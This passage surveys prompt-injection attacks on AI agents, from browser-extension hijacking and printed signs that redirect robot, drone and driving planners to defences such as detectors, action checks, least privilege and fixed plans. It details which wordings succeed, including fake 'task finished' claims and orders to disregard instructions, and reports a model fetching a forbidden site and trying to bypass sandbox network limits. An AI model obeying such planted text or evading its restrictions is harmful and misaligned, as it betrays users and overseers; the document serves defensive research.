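- In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude for Chrome it could control the agent, but could not read files or use the camera.

These differences help explain why the official severity scores were so far apart, at 8.8 out of 10 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. An ordinary extension cannot open a user's files or camera, so in Chrome the assistant gave the attacker access that the extension alone could not.

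Google had fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, in version 143.0.7499.192, after an earlier report by the same researcher. Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw on 2 July, in version 150.0.4078.48. The findings for Comet, Opera Neon and Claude are not in the public vulnerability database and rest on Forever Security's own account. However, the company says the makers of all five products paid it rewards. The Hacker News describes BragJack as a demonstration, not an attack seen in the wild.

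In November Weizman, the researcher behind BragJack, extended this kind of attack beyond the browser. *ThisBash Escape* describes a flaw in Claude Dispatch, a feature for sending work from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which can run commands on a computer. An extension that could control claude.ai could use Dispatch to run code on any computer where Claude Desktop was signed in to the same account. An extension in someone's home browser could therefore run code on their work laptop.

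Anthropic is retiring Dispatch. Weizman argues that the problem will remain because other Claude features, including remote control of its coding agent, also let a website direct an agent on the user's computer. Forever Security sells security products, so it has an interest in that conclusion. But a user who wants to start work from a phone needs some remote channel to the computer, and whoever takes over that channel gets the agent's permissions.

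## Do robots and vehicles face the same attacks in the physical world?

When a VLM plans for a robot arm, a drone or a car, an attacker can print an instruction on paper for the model to read through a camera, much as a browser agent reads a planted comment on a web page. In experiments, these printed instructions often change the model's plan. But a robot has to obey some of the writing around it, such as a road closure sign, so its developers can't tell it to ignore all text. Equipment that doesn't read the signs can still block many dangerous movements, which gives these developers an advantage over developers of software agents.

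### From a note on the table to a plan

The model receives the operator's command and the camera frame, including any writing in view. It then writes a plan that specifies, for example, which object to pick up and where to put it. A controller, which is ordinary software, receives only this plan and converts it into movements, so it cannot check whether a choice came from the operator or from a note on the table.

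Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation*, tested attacks on the planning step. They photographed a table under a robot arm, with three coloured baskets, plastic fruit and vegetables, and one of 20 printed notes in view. They then asked three models to plan how to put fruit in the blue basket. The plan followed the note instead in 27.0% of trials with GPT-4o, 29.4% with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 5.0% with Qwen3-VL-32B. The arm never moved, so these figures measure plans and not physical harm.

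Notes that looked like ordinary labels never worked. Notes written to carry the authority of an operator, a control system or a safety rule worked on GPT-4o and Gemini in 57% to 80% of trials, depending on the command. More detailed commands didn't protect the robot. Notes that changed the sorting rule always failed when the command only named the right basket, but they succeeded in 20% of trials on GPT-4o and 38% on Gemini when the command spelled out the whole rule.

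The researchers also split each success rate into two parts:

success rate ≈ share of trials in which the model mentions the note × share of those in which it complies

This gives about 27% for GPT-4o (35.1% × 76.7%) and about 5% for Qwen (24.2% × 20.7%). Gemini mentioned the note more often than GPT-4o but complied less often when it did. The models had to choose a basket before explaining their choice, so the explanations are imperfect evidence of what caused it.

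Covering all text in the photo before the model received it stopped every attack. Sorting plastic fruit requires no reading, but a robot that fetches medicine needs to read the labels, so it could not use this defense.

### Angle, distance and light

An attacker who edits a web page knows roughly how it will look to the agent. A sign on a wall looks different from every position. Its width in the camera image is approximately:

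f × w × cos θ / d

Here f is the camera's focal length in pixels, w is the sign's real width, d is its distance from the camera, and θ is the angle by which it is turned away. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a sign 30 cm wide covers 60 pixels at 5 metres and 30 pixels at 10 metres. If the sign at 10 metres is also turned 60 degrees away, it covers only 15 pixels. For a model that uses one visual token per 28 × 28 pixels, the whole message is then about half a token wide. Glare, darkness and motion blur can make it even harder to read.

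Printed adversarial patterns depend on fine detail, which cameras soon lose as distance increases. *Universal Camouflage Attack on Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that its pattern misled driving models 78% of the time at 5 metres and 56% at 10 metres, and less often at shallow camera angles. Attackers can partly compensate by optimising one pattern over many viewing conditions, as they do for malicious image patches on changing screens. *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2026) traces this approach to printed patches and traffic-sign stickers that fooled earlier image classifiers.

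Words can survive these changes better, as long as the model can still read them. In *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026) put printed instructions in view of a ground vehicle's camera. They report success rates above 80% under varying distance, lighting, text rotation and motion blur, even though the attacker did not know what the user would ask.

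The attacker can also choose where to put the sign. Li and Chen (2026), in *Extended to Reality*, describe software that searches for the best position and orientation of an object carrying text, such as a whiteboard. It scores each placement as:

Y − 0.3V

Y is 1 if the attack works and 0 if it fails, and V runs from 0 for a realistic placement to 1 for an absurd one, such as a board floating in the air. Because the penalty never exceeds 0.3, an absurd placement that works still scores higher than a realistic one that fails. In one example, a whiteboard made a model describe a suburban neighbourhood as a library. That could mislead a robot that relies on the description, but it is a smaller achievement than controlling the robot's movements.

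### Signs that redirect drones and vehicles

*CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) aims to control decisions directly. The name stands for command hijacking against embodied AI, meaning AI that acts through a physical body. A language model proposes short phrases for a sign, tries them on the target model and learns from the failures. A second search then tries the phrases in different colours and keeps the combination that works on the most images. The attacker must be able to query the target model and know the instructions its developer gave it, but doesn't need access to its internals.

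The researchers tested GPT-4o and InternVL2.5, a small open model, on three tasks. A drone chose a roof for an emergency landing, a driving agent chose its next action, and a drone looked for a particular police car. The table shows how often the model gave the answer the attacker wanted on images the attacker had not used to design the sign.

| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
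|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency landing | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |
| Finding a police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |

InternVL often gave the attacker's answer even with no sign present, so its ordinary mistakes account for part of the attack's success rates against it. GPT-4o rarely gave that answer without a sign, and nearly all of its errors came from the signs.

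A sign designed for a single view of the landing site worked on GPT-4o 84.4% of the time in that view, but only 48.4% of the time on new images. A sign designed for many views worked 72.8% of the time on those views and 71.4% on new images. The wording mattered more than the colours. In the landing task, poor wording in optimised colours succeeded 6.3% of the time, good wording in plain colours 25.5%, and good wording in optimised colours 72.8%. An adversarial pattern did much worse, even though the attacker had full access to the open model it targeted. It succeeded 10% of the time when it covered 5.5% of the image and 40% when it covered 64%.

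Most of these tests used still images, but the researchers also ran the landing task in a flight simulator. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. A sign on the other, debris-covered roof diverted the drone in 92% of flights, even though the height, angle and light kept changing.

In the physical test, one small robotic vehicle was parked in front of another, so the correct command was to stop. GPT-4o gave the rear vehicle the command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a printed sign on the vehicle in front and 92.5% with a sign beside the route. InternVL's rates were 17.4%, 54.3% and 42.1% respectively. These rates count the models' commands in response to photos from the vehicle's camera, not crashes. One of GPT-4o's explanations mentioned that moving forward could cause a collision, then cited the sign as evidence that it was safe.

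CHAI is better evidence about research prototypes than about cars on the road. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and both models were general-purpose, not trained specifically to drive. Ling and colleagues also note that VLMs are too slow for cars' safety-critical control loops, and that developers mostly use them in cars to describe or explain the scene.

### Why a robot cannot ignore every sign

A robot that ignored all writing would defeat CHAI, but it would also ignore a road worker holding up a stop sign. Checking who wrote each instruction works in a home with a few known residents, but Burbano and colleagues point out that on a public street, nobody can list in advance everyone who may need to direct the robot.

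*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (Chang, Xue and colleagues, April 2026) named this problem "trust boundary confusion". A trust boundary separates the inputs a system trusts from those it doesn't, and writing in a robot's surroundings can belong on either side. A sign telling a car to turn right might lead it around a roadblock, advertise a car park or send it off a cliff. An agent can fail by ignoring a sign it needs to follow, or by following one that is irrelevant or harmful.

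The researchers tested agents built on seven models in two settings, image editing and robot manipulation. They added text to each picture, either helpful (such as a notice that a microwave was out of use) or misleading (such as an order to throw away the object in the robot's hand). They counted a trial as a success if the agent's plan was closer to the text's goal than to the user's, so even a partial change of plan could count.

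Most of the models could read the text, but many ignored it when planning. GPT-4o was among the most responsive, and the researchers used its image-editing agent to compare different wordings. Plain misleading text worked 7.8% of the time. Claiming that the task was finished and ordering the model to disregard earlier instructions raised this to 28.7%. Also adding warnings and a warning symbol lowered it to 4.7%, perhaps because the message became too long.

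They also tested noise-based injection, which uses adversarial perturbations instead of words. When the attacker had full access to Qwen2.5-VL, misleading perturbations succeeded up to 94.2% of the time. The same images worked on GPT-4o at most 1.3% of the time. The researchers consider this method less practical against robots because the attacker would have to alter the camera's image.

Their defence separates perception from decision by calling the model three times. The first call lists every instruction or warning in the image. The second compares the list with the user's request and labels the list "helpful" or "misleading". The third writes a plan based only on the list if it is labelled "helpful", or only on the user's request if the list is labelled "misleading".

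| Model | Followed misleading text, no defence | Followed misleading text, with defence | Followed helpful text, no defence | Followed helpful text, with defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.0% | 0.7% | 65.0% | 99.0% |
| GPT-5 | 0% | 0% | 3.7% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.5% | 0.7% | 45.3% | 100% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11.5% | 3.3% | 9.3% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 1.5% | 0.7% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
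| InternVL3-8B | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.0% | 91.0% |
| DeepSeek-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 3.0% | 38.0% |

The agents improved most at following helpful text, which most of them had ignored without the defense. Both new steps were necessary. When Gemini listed the text without judging it, its rate of following misleading text rose from 5.5% to 36.0%, because it now paid attention to the text but had no better way to decide whether to trust it.

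The GPT-4o figures with the defence closely match the paper's separate image-editing results, so the table may not be reliable for robots. Chang and colleagues say that agents were most vulnerable in robot manipulation. Their physical evidence for the defence includes only individual examples. In one, an undefended robot arm ignored a handwritten wet-paint warning, and in another it stopped work because of words in a nearby artwork. The defended arm handled both situations correctly.

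The all-or-nothing verdict is also risky, because an attacker who fools the second call gets a plan that ignores the user completely. The first call helps the attacker a little by converting the sign into ordinary text that can influence the second call's verdict. Against adversarial perturbations, the defence only lowered the attack success rate from 94.2% to 56.2%, while JPEG compression lowered it to 3.6%. Three calls in a row may also take too long for a moving car.

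### Where researchers have concentrated

In *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) classified 58 attack records and 61 defence records collected up to 15 August 2026. A record can fall into several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100%.

| Part of the agent | Attack records | Defence records |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and sensors | 50.0% | 32.8% |
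| Actions, code and tools | 50.0% | 75.4% |
| Signs and other meaningful objects nearby | 17.2% | 8.2% |
| Context and memory | 3.4% | 3.3% |

The review distinguishes signs that the camera reads correctly from patterns that corrupt what it sees. But it also counts eight of its ten records on signs and similar objects, including CHAI, under perception, so the 50% figure covers more than faulty vision.

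These counts of papers don't measure how often attacks happen or how much harm they do, since a successful laboratory attack counts the same as any other record. Liu, Guo and colleagues suggest that perception and action attract attention partly because researchers can measure them easily. The 3.4% for context and memory represents two records, so reclassifying one record could halve the figure or raise it by half. The gap is still notable because a robot that saves a false sign as a fact about a building could act on it long after someone removes the sign.

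Research on robots also differs from research on agents in general, where Hossain, Hossain and Ansari found few papers about actions. Robot researchers may pay more attention to actions because a robot's mistakes can injure people, but the two reviews also used different categories.

### Stopping a robot whose plan is wrong

Unlike a software agent, a robot can hit someone or drop a heavy object. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng et al., 2026) describes how an error in perception can grow as it passes into reasoning, planning and action. Movement adds to the problem because a wrong turn changes what the camera sees next.

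However, physical attacks are harder to scale. One malicious web page can reach agents anywhere, while a sign affects only the robots that pass it, and somebody has to put it there. A robot may also fail to carry out a bad plan because its arm can't reach the object or it lacks the skill.

Robots can also have safeguards that don't depend on understanding language. A collision check can measure the distance to an obstacle and apply the brakes, whatever the model has decided. In the CHAI vehicle test, such a check could have prevented a crash even though the sign had fooled the model. The distance a robot needs to stop is:

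v × t + v² / (2a)

where v is its speed, t is the delay before braking and a is how quickly it slows down. With a delay of half a second and braking at 2 metres per second squared, a robot moving at 2 metres per second needs 2 metres to stop. At 1 metre per second it needs only 0.75 metres. A speed limit therefore gives the collision check more time to work, and a limit on force reduces the injury if the check fails.

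For a software agent, the closest equivalent is a spending limit or a block on certain commands. But a program can't check whether an email is going to the wrong person as directly as a sensor can measure the distance to a wall.

Liu, Guo and colleagues recommend running fast geometric checks continuously and, less often, using slower models to review the meaning of a plan. The fast checks will miss harm that involves no collision, such as delivering the wrong medicine or following the wrong car. They also fail if the attacker can falsify the measurements they use, so a distance sensor separate from the camera gives better protection than a second program working from the same image.

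An attacker may want a robot to stop. The review cites attacks that freeze a robot or trigger its safety rules until it refuses to work. A warehouse robot can usually wait for a person to check on it, but a drone making an emergency landing can't wait because it still has to come down.

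## Which defences exist, and what does each one stop?

Developers can try to stop an attack when they train the model, when they write its prompt, when content arrives, when the model proposes an action, or when the software carries the action out. All but the last of these defences depend on a model or program recognising that something is wrong, whereas limits in the surrounding software can work even when the attack goes undetected.

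### Training the model to resist

Anthropic puts prompt injections into simulated web pages during training and rewards Claude for recognising them and refusing to comply. This adds no delay when the agent runs and needs no extra software. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, injections written by professional testers succeeded in 3.70% of attempts on a browser agent with other safeguards off, compared with 31.5% for the previous version, Opus 4.8. The two models differ in more than their injection training, so training may not explain the whole drop. General ability alone is not enough to stop injections, since they succeeded in 29.7% of attempts against Mythos 5, which is better than Opus 5 at exploiting software flaws.

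Developers usually run automated attack tools and train the agent on every attack that works. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports a November experiment in which the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker agent. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH used two tools to attack Qwen3-4B, a small open text model, on 560 practice tasks. They retrained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks, then tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

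| Attack tool | Practice tasks it broke | Successful attacks collected | Tasks hijacked after retraining, worst of three new attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The researchers think the tools kept repeating a few tricks. Once a false claim works on an agent, such as that its task is already finished, the tool keeps generating attacks that use it. Each tool has a rule meant to vary its attacks, but the rule only compares wording. RL-Hammer could satisfy its rule by changing capital letters or adding a few irrelevant words. An agent trained on thousands of these rewordings may learn to resist those few tricks but remain vulnerable to others.

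The table shows 19 hijacked tasks against 11, out of 40 that the researchers chose because simple attacks had already succeeded on them. The same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried. However, they compared two different tools, not a small and a large sample from one tool, so the result doesn't show that extra attacks do harm by themselves. *AutoPI* (2026) cites more direct evidence from another study, in which adding machine-generated attacks that clustered around two templates raised the success rate of an unfamiliar type of attack from 25.7% to 30.7%. It also cites a model whose early versions were trained to recognise injections in tool results and then became more likely to obey instructions planted in text that a user pastes in.

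The Waterloo team's remedy, PIPETTE, sorts successful attacks by technique and gives the attack tool an extra reward for finding a new technique. It also trains the agent to check that each action serves the user's request before taking it. Without that step, an agent trained to resist attacks can learn to quit whenever data looks suspicious, leaving the user's task unfinished. The retrained Qwen3-4B completed 65.0% of ordinary tasks, compared with 61.9% for the original.

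Even with more varied training, an agent cannot check some claims, such as the email saying that a department head has approved a refund.

### Warnings and worked examples in the prompt

A developer who cannot retrain a model can change its instructions, but plain warnings do little. *In-Context Defense in Computer Agents* (Yang, Ci and Shou, 2025) reports that telling a GPT-4o agent to ignore pop-ups reduced the success rate of pop-up attacks by only 7.6% of its original value. Warnings about planted form fields made attacks using those fields more successful.

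Their alternative, In-Context Defense, puts a few worked examples in the prompt, each with a screenshot, a user's request and a sample answer. The answer first lists anything on the screen that looks deceptive or distracting, and then gives an action. Some examples show an ordinary page and an answer that finds nothing unusual, so that the agent doesn't treat everything as suspicious.

| Attack on GPT-4o | Success without examples | Success with examples |
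|---|---|---|
| Pop-ups | 58.3% | 5.1% |
| Planted form fields, three versions | 41.5–42.7% | 3.5–17.0% |
| Distracting advertisements, three versions | 17.4–26.6% | 0% |

The examples worked better when the analysis came before the plan. If the plan comes first and already includes clicking a pop-up, the model may write an analysis that supports the click.

Fewer than three examples were enough to defend against a given type of attack, and the agents did about as well as before on ordinary tasks. The main drawback is longer input, because the software sends the examples with every call. At 1,334 tokens per screenshot, six examples would add about 8,000 tokens per step.

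This defence is weakest against attacks that don't resemble its examples, and Yang and colleagues wrote examples for each attack they tested. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues later tried the defence on a small open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, with pop-ups that looked like ordinary notices. A computer-use agent completed the attacker's task in 36.9% of runs, down from 92.0% without the examples, because the pop-ups resembled the ones in its examples. A browser-use agent got no protection. It completed the attacker's task in 90.9% of runs with the examples and 89.3% without them.

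### Detectors that examine a page before the agent acts

A detector is a separate program that inspects each page and can stop the agent if it finds an injection. Developers can add one without changing the agent's model.

Cao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *WARD*, trained two small VLMs to detect attacks in web pages. WARD reads the user's request, the screenshot and the page's code, then reports whether there is an attack, where it is and what the attacker wants. The main training set has 177,585 samples from 709 web addresses and ten imitation platforms, such as email and social media sites. About half the samples are harmless, but many of those contain the same kinds of banners, pop-ups or comments as the attacks, so WARD cannot score well by treating every pop-up as hostile.

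A detector also reads the attacker's text, so an attacker can write text aimed at it, for instance a fake verdict that the page is safe. Before WARD was trained on such tricks, one version caught only 17.3% of VPI-Bench attacks that put fake verdicts in both the screenshot and the code. After that training, it caught all of them. In a last stage of training, another model repeatedly rewrote attacks to get past WARD, and WARD was trained on the ones that succeeded.

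WARD caught every attack in four test sets that it had not trained on, including VPI-Bench and WASP. It raised false alarms on about 0.25% of steps in ordinary web tasks. If false alarms were independent, a 20-step task would have about a 5% chance of at least one. WARD runs alongside the agent's model and finishes first, so it adds no delay, but it needs a graphics processor.

Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *SnapGuard*, describe a detector that needs only a screenshot and an ordinary processor. It uses a visual check and a text check. For the visual check, let g be how sharply brightness changes at a given pixel. SnapGuard calculates how much g varies across the screenshot:

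variance = mean of g² − (mean of g)²

SnapGuard flags any page with a variance score below 4,450. A normal page mixes text, photos and empty space, so its variance is high, but Du and colleagues found that attacked pages tend to be smoother. Two clean examples scored 17,360 and 16,822, and two attacked ones scored 457 and 2,672.

For the text check, SnapGuard makes a second copy of the screenshot and inverts every pixel brighter than 240. It extracts the text from both copies and searches for phrases such as requests for passwords or invitations to click a link. Inversion can expose faint text because letters with a brightness of 235 on a white page stay at 235 while the background turns black. But letters at 250 are inverted along with the background and still differ from it by only 5.

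SnapGuard caught 66% of attacks on average across eight types and took 1.81 seconds per screenshot. GPT-4o, asked to judge the same images, caught 55% with no false alarms but took 14.5 seconds. SnapGuard flagged 4% of clean images with text in them but 14% of clean screenshots. At that rate per step, an agent would trigger at least one false alarm in about 95% of 20-step tasks. SnapGuard caught 13% of screenshots attacked through altered product images, which is about how often it flags clean ones, so it was no better than chance against that attack.

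Some attacks contain almost nothing that a detector can find. In the pages that Zhang, Zhong and colleagues built, a pop-up might contain a request to sign in again, and only the page's code showed that its button led to the attacker. When the larger WARD model checked its screenshots, a computer-use agent completed the attacker's task in 91.5% of runs, compared with 92.0% without WARD. SnapGuard lowered the rate to 24.3%, but nearly all of its alarms came from the smoothness check, which does not assess the pop-up's purpose.

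If a harmful sign-in notice looks exactly like a genuine one, a detector that uses only appearance has to flag both or neither. Retraining the WARD detector on the attack pages reduced the attacks' success to zero, but raised false alarms on legitimate notices from 1.1% to 38.9% for the computer-use agent and to 76.7% for the browser-use agent. To do better, a detector would need to know where the notice's button leads and have some way of judging whether to trust that destination.

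### Checks on what the agent is about to do

An action check tests whether the click or command the model proposes serves the user's request. It can catch an attack without detecting the injection itself if the resulting action is clearly off-task. It can also catch the model's own mistakes, such as deleting the wrong file.

*When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) presents DeAction, which checks an agent's proposed actions in two stages. A language model first quickly checks whether the action is an obvious step in the task, such as opening an email program to send an email. If it is, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, the model checks the screen for planted instructions, works out what the action does, predicts its consequences and compares them with the user's goal. If it finds a problem, DeAction sends the agent an explanation and has it propose another action, up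 to three times.

After each step, DeAction uses a model to write a short summary of what happened, averaging 41 tokens. Later checks use these summaries rather than every old screenshot. In tests, this was faster and more accurate than supplying the screenshots.

| Agent | Attack success, without and with DeAction | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with DeAction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60% → 6% | 42.9% → 40.7% |
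| OpenAI's computer-use agent | 42% → 4% | 26.0% → 30.7% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 32% → 2% | 39.0% → 39.6% |

The attack rates are all multiples of 2%, which suggests 50 test cases, so the last three probably represent three, two and one successful attacks. With DeAction, agents also completed more of their users' tasks under attack, because it redirects them to the task instead of just stopping them.

The checks took an average of 7.2 seconds of each 28.1-second step. That delay gives a live page more time to change before the click, so the software still has to recheck the target.

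False alarms are harder to judge. On a separate set of 2,264 human-labelled actions, the most accurate version of DeAction caught 76.8% of the misaligned ones, and 89.9% of its alarms were correct. This implies that it flagged about 7% of the harmless actions. But 44% of the actions in that set were misaligned, far more than in normal use. If only one action in 100 were misaligned, DeAction would flag about eight misaligned actions and 68 harmless ones in every 1,000. Most of these false alarms would delay the agent, since it gets another try.

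A weaker checking model can cause many more false alarms. When Zhang, Zhong and colleagues ran DeAction with Qwen3-VL-8B as the checking model, it raised alarms in 43 of 60 harmless browser-use runs and 5 of 60 computer-use runs.

An action check also reads the screen the attacker has manipulated, and Ning and colleagues found that well-disguised instructions could fool both stages. The check sometimes misidentified what lay at the coordinates of a click. In other cases it interpreted the action correctly but defined what was relevant to the task too narrowly. An action that fits the request, such as signing in to continue shopping, gives the check little basis for flagging it, even if the sign-in page is fake.

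Anthropic combines a detector with an action check. In many of its products, software it calls probes inspects each tool result before the model acts on it. A feature called auto mode adds a classifier that can block dangerous tool calls. If an attack gets past the probes with probability a and past the classifier with probability b, and the two fail independently, it gets past both with probability:

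a × b

If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and fail independently, together they miss 1%. But they may not fail independently, because a request that looks routine on the page can lead to an action that also looks routine.

In the browser tests from the Opus 5 system card, auto mode reduced successful attacks from 31.5% to 0.08% of attempts for Opus 4.8, and from 3.70% to zero for Opus 5. The Opus 5 test covered only 129 scenarios, with ten attempts each, so attacks could still succeed in about 2% of similar scenarios. Anthropic does not give a false alarm rate with these results.

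Probes alone protected Opus 4.8 much less when it used a computer through screenshots than when it used a browser. The share of attack attempts that succeeded fell from 7.14% to 5.11%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from seven to eight out of 14. Differences in the attacks and the interface may explain part of the difference in results. The quality of the safeguards also matters. On the older Opus 4.5, Anthropic's original browser safeguards lowered attack success only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while an improved set lowered it to 1.4%.

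### Limits that hold when the model is fooled

Least privilege means giving a program only the access its current task requires. An agent that compares lamps does not need a payment card, and one that summarises the news does not need access to email. If the software withholds that access, even a persuasive instruction to spend money or read messages will fail. If the agent in the earlier example had only one private account and one way to send information out, it would have four possible leaks instead of 60.

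It is hard to decide in advance what access a task requires. "Sort out my trip" might involve email, a calendar, an airline and a bank. Broad access leaves room for an attack, while narrow access makes the agent stop and ask. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) describes CSAgent, which automates part of this decision. CSAgent analyses an application beforehand and produces rules for which operations are allowed in which circumstances. When a request arrives, it infers the user's intent and checks each action against the rules before the action runs. The researchers connected it to agents that use commands, programming interfaces and phone screens. Such a rule can stop an agent from opening the payment page during a search, but if the task calls for a payment, it will not stop the agent from paying the wrong person.

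Giving the agent its own accounts applies the same principle to logins. The agent might have its own email address, read-only access to a shared calendar and a prepaid card holding $100. A hijacked agent could then spend at most $100 by card and could not send messages from its owner's address. Separate accounts work poorly when the task involves the owner's own account. An agent cannot tidy Ana's inbox without access to it, although the mail service could let it move messages but not send them.

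A sandbox is a closed environment, such as a virtual computer, that limits which files and network addresses a program can reach. If an agent runs a malicious file inside one, the owner's files outside it are safe as long as the malicious file can't escape. A rule that blocks unknown addresses can also stop stolen data from leaving. But an agent signed in to a bank from inside a sandbox can still empty the account, because the account is outside the sandbox.

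A sandbox has to enforce its limits in software because an agent may ignore written ones, even without an attacker. While monitoring internal use of Opus 5, Anthropic saw a near-final version use a command to fetch a website, which its instructions had forbidden. An earlier version tried to get around network restrictions to run web searches from a closed environment, but failed because the environment lacked the flaw it tried to exploit. Anthropic saw attempts to get around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, and in each case the model was trying to finish its user's task.

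In a browser, software can apply rules to the requests sent to websites, which show what the agent is doing more clearly than a click does. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) cite the sandbox CeLLMate as an example. They note that desktop programs have no equivalent place to intercept an action, so software there has only the click's coordinates to check.

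### Asking the user

Confirmation gives the final decision to someone who knows the task's purpose. It is most useful before irreversible actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to new recipients.

People get tired of approving an agent's requests. If an agent asks for approval 30 times a day and one request in 3,000 is malicious, the first malicious request will arrive after about 100 days, on average, and by then the user may be clicking "Allow" without reading. Asking only about irreversible actions might reduce the 30 daily requests to two or three, but the agent would then take every other action without a person's approval.

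If the model writes the confirmation request, a hijacked model can describe a transfer to a thief as "paying the invoice". In the desktop timing experiment, the agent reported that it had clicked "Place Order" when it had clicked the attacker's window. The confirmation should therefore take the recipient and amount directly from the action that the software is about to perform. This is simple when the agent calls a payment tool with named inputs, but much harder when it clicks a button. In that case, the user may have to rely on the bank's own confirmation page.

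### Fixing the plan before reading anything untrusted

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, plans the task before reading any untrusted content. A planner model receives only the user's request and writes a complete program for the task, which ordinary software then runs. A second model reads the untrusted content, such as emails and web pages, but it can only fill in values that the program asks for.

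For example, if a user asks the agent to email tomorrow's meeting notes to Sam, the planner might write a program with three steps: find the notes, look up Sam's address and send the email. The notes may contain an instruction to delete the calendar, but the planner never reads them and the program has no step that deletes anything. Security engineers call this control-flow integrity, which means an attacker cannot change which operations run or under what conditions. CaMeL also restricts where values can go, so private notes, for instance, cannot be sent to an unapproved address.

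Screens make this much harder because an agent normally looks at each one before choosing its next action. The planner cannot know in advance whether the browser is already open, where a button will appear or whether a cookie notice will cover the page. If ten such questions each had two possible answers, there would be 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of answers.

Foerster and colleagues handle this by having the planner write checks into the program. At each stage, the second model describes the screen. Another call compares the description with a condition such as "a cookie notice is visible" and returns true or false, and the software follows the matching branch. Because the program checks each condition only when it matters, the planner doesn't have to write out every combination, but the programs are still far longer than those for agents that call well-defined tools.

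| Average per plan | CaMeL with defined tools | CaMeL adapted to screens |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 39.7 |

About half of a typical screen plan consists of fallbacks that a given run never uses. The system used 1.88 times as many tokens as the same agent without the defence. Fides, a related design that consults the planner after every step but hides untrusted content from it, used 29.6 times as many.

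The paper reports that its design retains up to 57% of a frontier model's performance. That figure comes from 109 tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of ordinary desktop work. These appear to be the tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the defence. With a fixed plan, the agent solved 56.9% of them in at least one of five attempts, but only 28.4% on the first attempt. The first-attempt rate is more relevant to tasks such as paying bills, which an agent cannot safely attempt five times to keep the best result.

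The reported 19% improvement for UI-TARS, a small open model, also depends on repeated attempts, because it compares three tries with the defence against a score without it, measured as in published results. Excluding 30 tasks that the benchmark counts as successes by default, UI-TARS solved about 17.7% of tasks without the defence and 15.0% on the first try with it. This loss is modest, and stronger planners may reduce it because results depended mostly on the planner.

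An attacker can still influence which branch of a fixed plan the software follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering. Most plans for web tasks include a step that closes a cookie notice if there is one. The researchers made an advertisement that looked like a cookie notice. The second model identified it as one, so the software followed the branch for closing it, and the click opened the attacker's site even though every operation was in the approved plan.

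One defence compares the screenshot with the page's code. It stopped some simple advertisements, whose code identified them as advertising, but missed ones that let the attacker replace that label. Another defence asks other models for a second opinion, but it could not reliably block fake notices without also blocking real ones. Advertisements with small pixel changes got past both defences.

Branch steering is harder when the attacker needs the agent to make several false readings in a row or has to match an unusual plan. A false cookie notice needs only one false reading and suits almost any website, while redirecting a money transfer might take several. CaMeL's rules about where values can go would help, but Foerster and colleagues left them out because a click has no fixed meaning that a rule could refer to.

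For some requests, the agent also cannot fix a plan in advance. If a user says "do what my manager asks in this email", the steps are in the untrusted text.

### Paying an invoice

Suppose Ana asks her agent to pay her cleaner's latest invoice. The cleaner usually charges $240. The agent has to find the invoice in Ana's email, read the amount and account number, open her bank's website, enter the details and submit the payment.

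A thief could try two attacks. In one, the thief sends an email containing faint text that tells the agent to send $5,000 to an unrelated account. In the other, the thief sends a convincing copy of the cleaner's $240 invoice, with a different account number and a note saying that she has changed banks. The table gives the likely result of each defence against both attacks, based on how the defence works, not on a test.

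| Defence | Step at which it acts | Hidden order to send $5,000 | Forged $240 invoice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training or prompt examples | Reading the email | Probably refuses | Probably accepts, since invoices normally include account numbers |
| Content detector | Reading the email | Probably raises an alarm | Probably finds nothing unusual |
| Fixed plan | Choosing what to do next | Blocks an extra payment, but false details could enter the planned one | Puts the thief's account number into the planned payment |
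| Action check | Entering the details | Probably blocks it as off-task | Probably allows it, because the payment matches Ana's request |
| $300 payment limit | Submitting the payment | Blocks it | Allows it |
| List of approved accounts | Submitting the payment | Blocks it | Blocks it |
| Confirmation by Ana | Submitting the payment | Blocks it if she reads the amount | Blocks it only if she checks the account number |

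The table omits the sandbox because the agent must be able to reach both the email and the bank, so a sandbox would have to allow both. A sandbox would help if the invoice were a malicious file.

The forged invoice gets past most of the defences because nothing about it looks like an attack. Companies lost money to the same trick long before they had agents. The list of approved accounts stops the payment whether or not the email looks genuine, but only if the agent's login cannot add accounts to the list. Otherwise the thief's note could lead the agent to add the new account before paying it. The bank is the best place to enforce both the list and the limit on the login, because software around a computer-use agent may receive only clicks. The agent also should not save the new number as the cleaner's, or it could use that poisoned memory for next month's payment.

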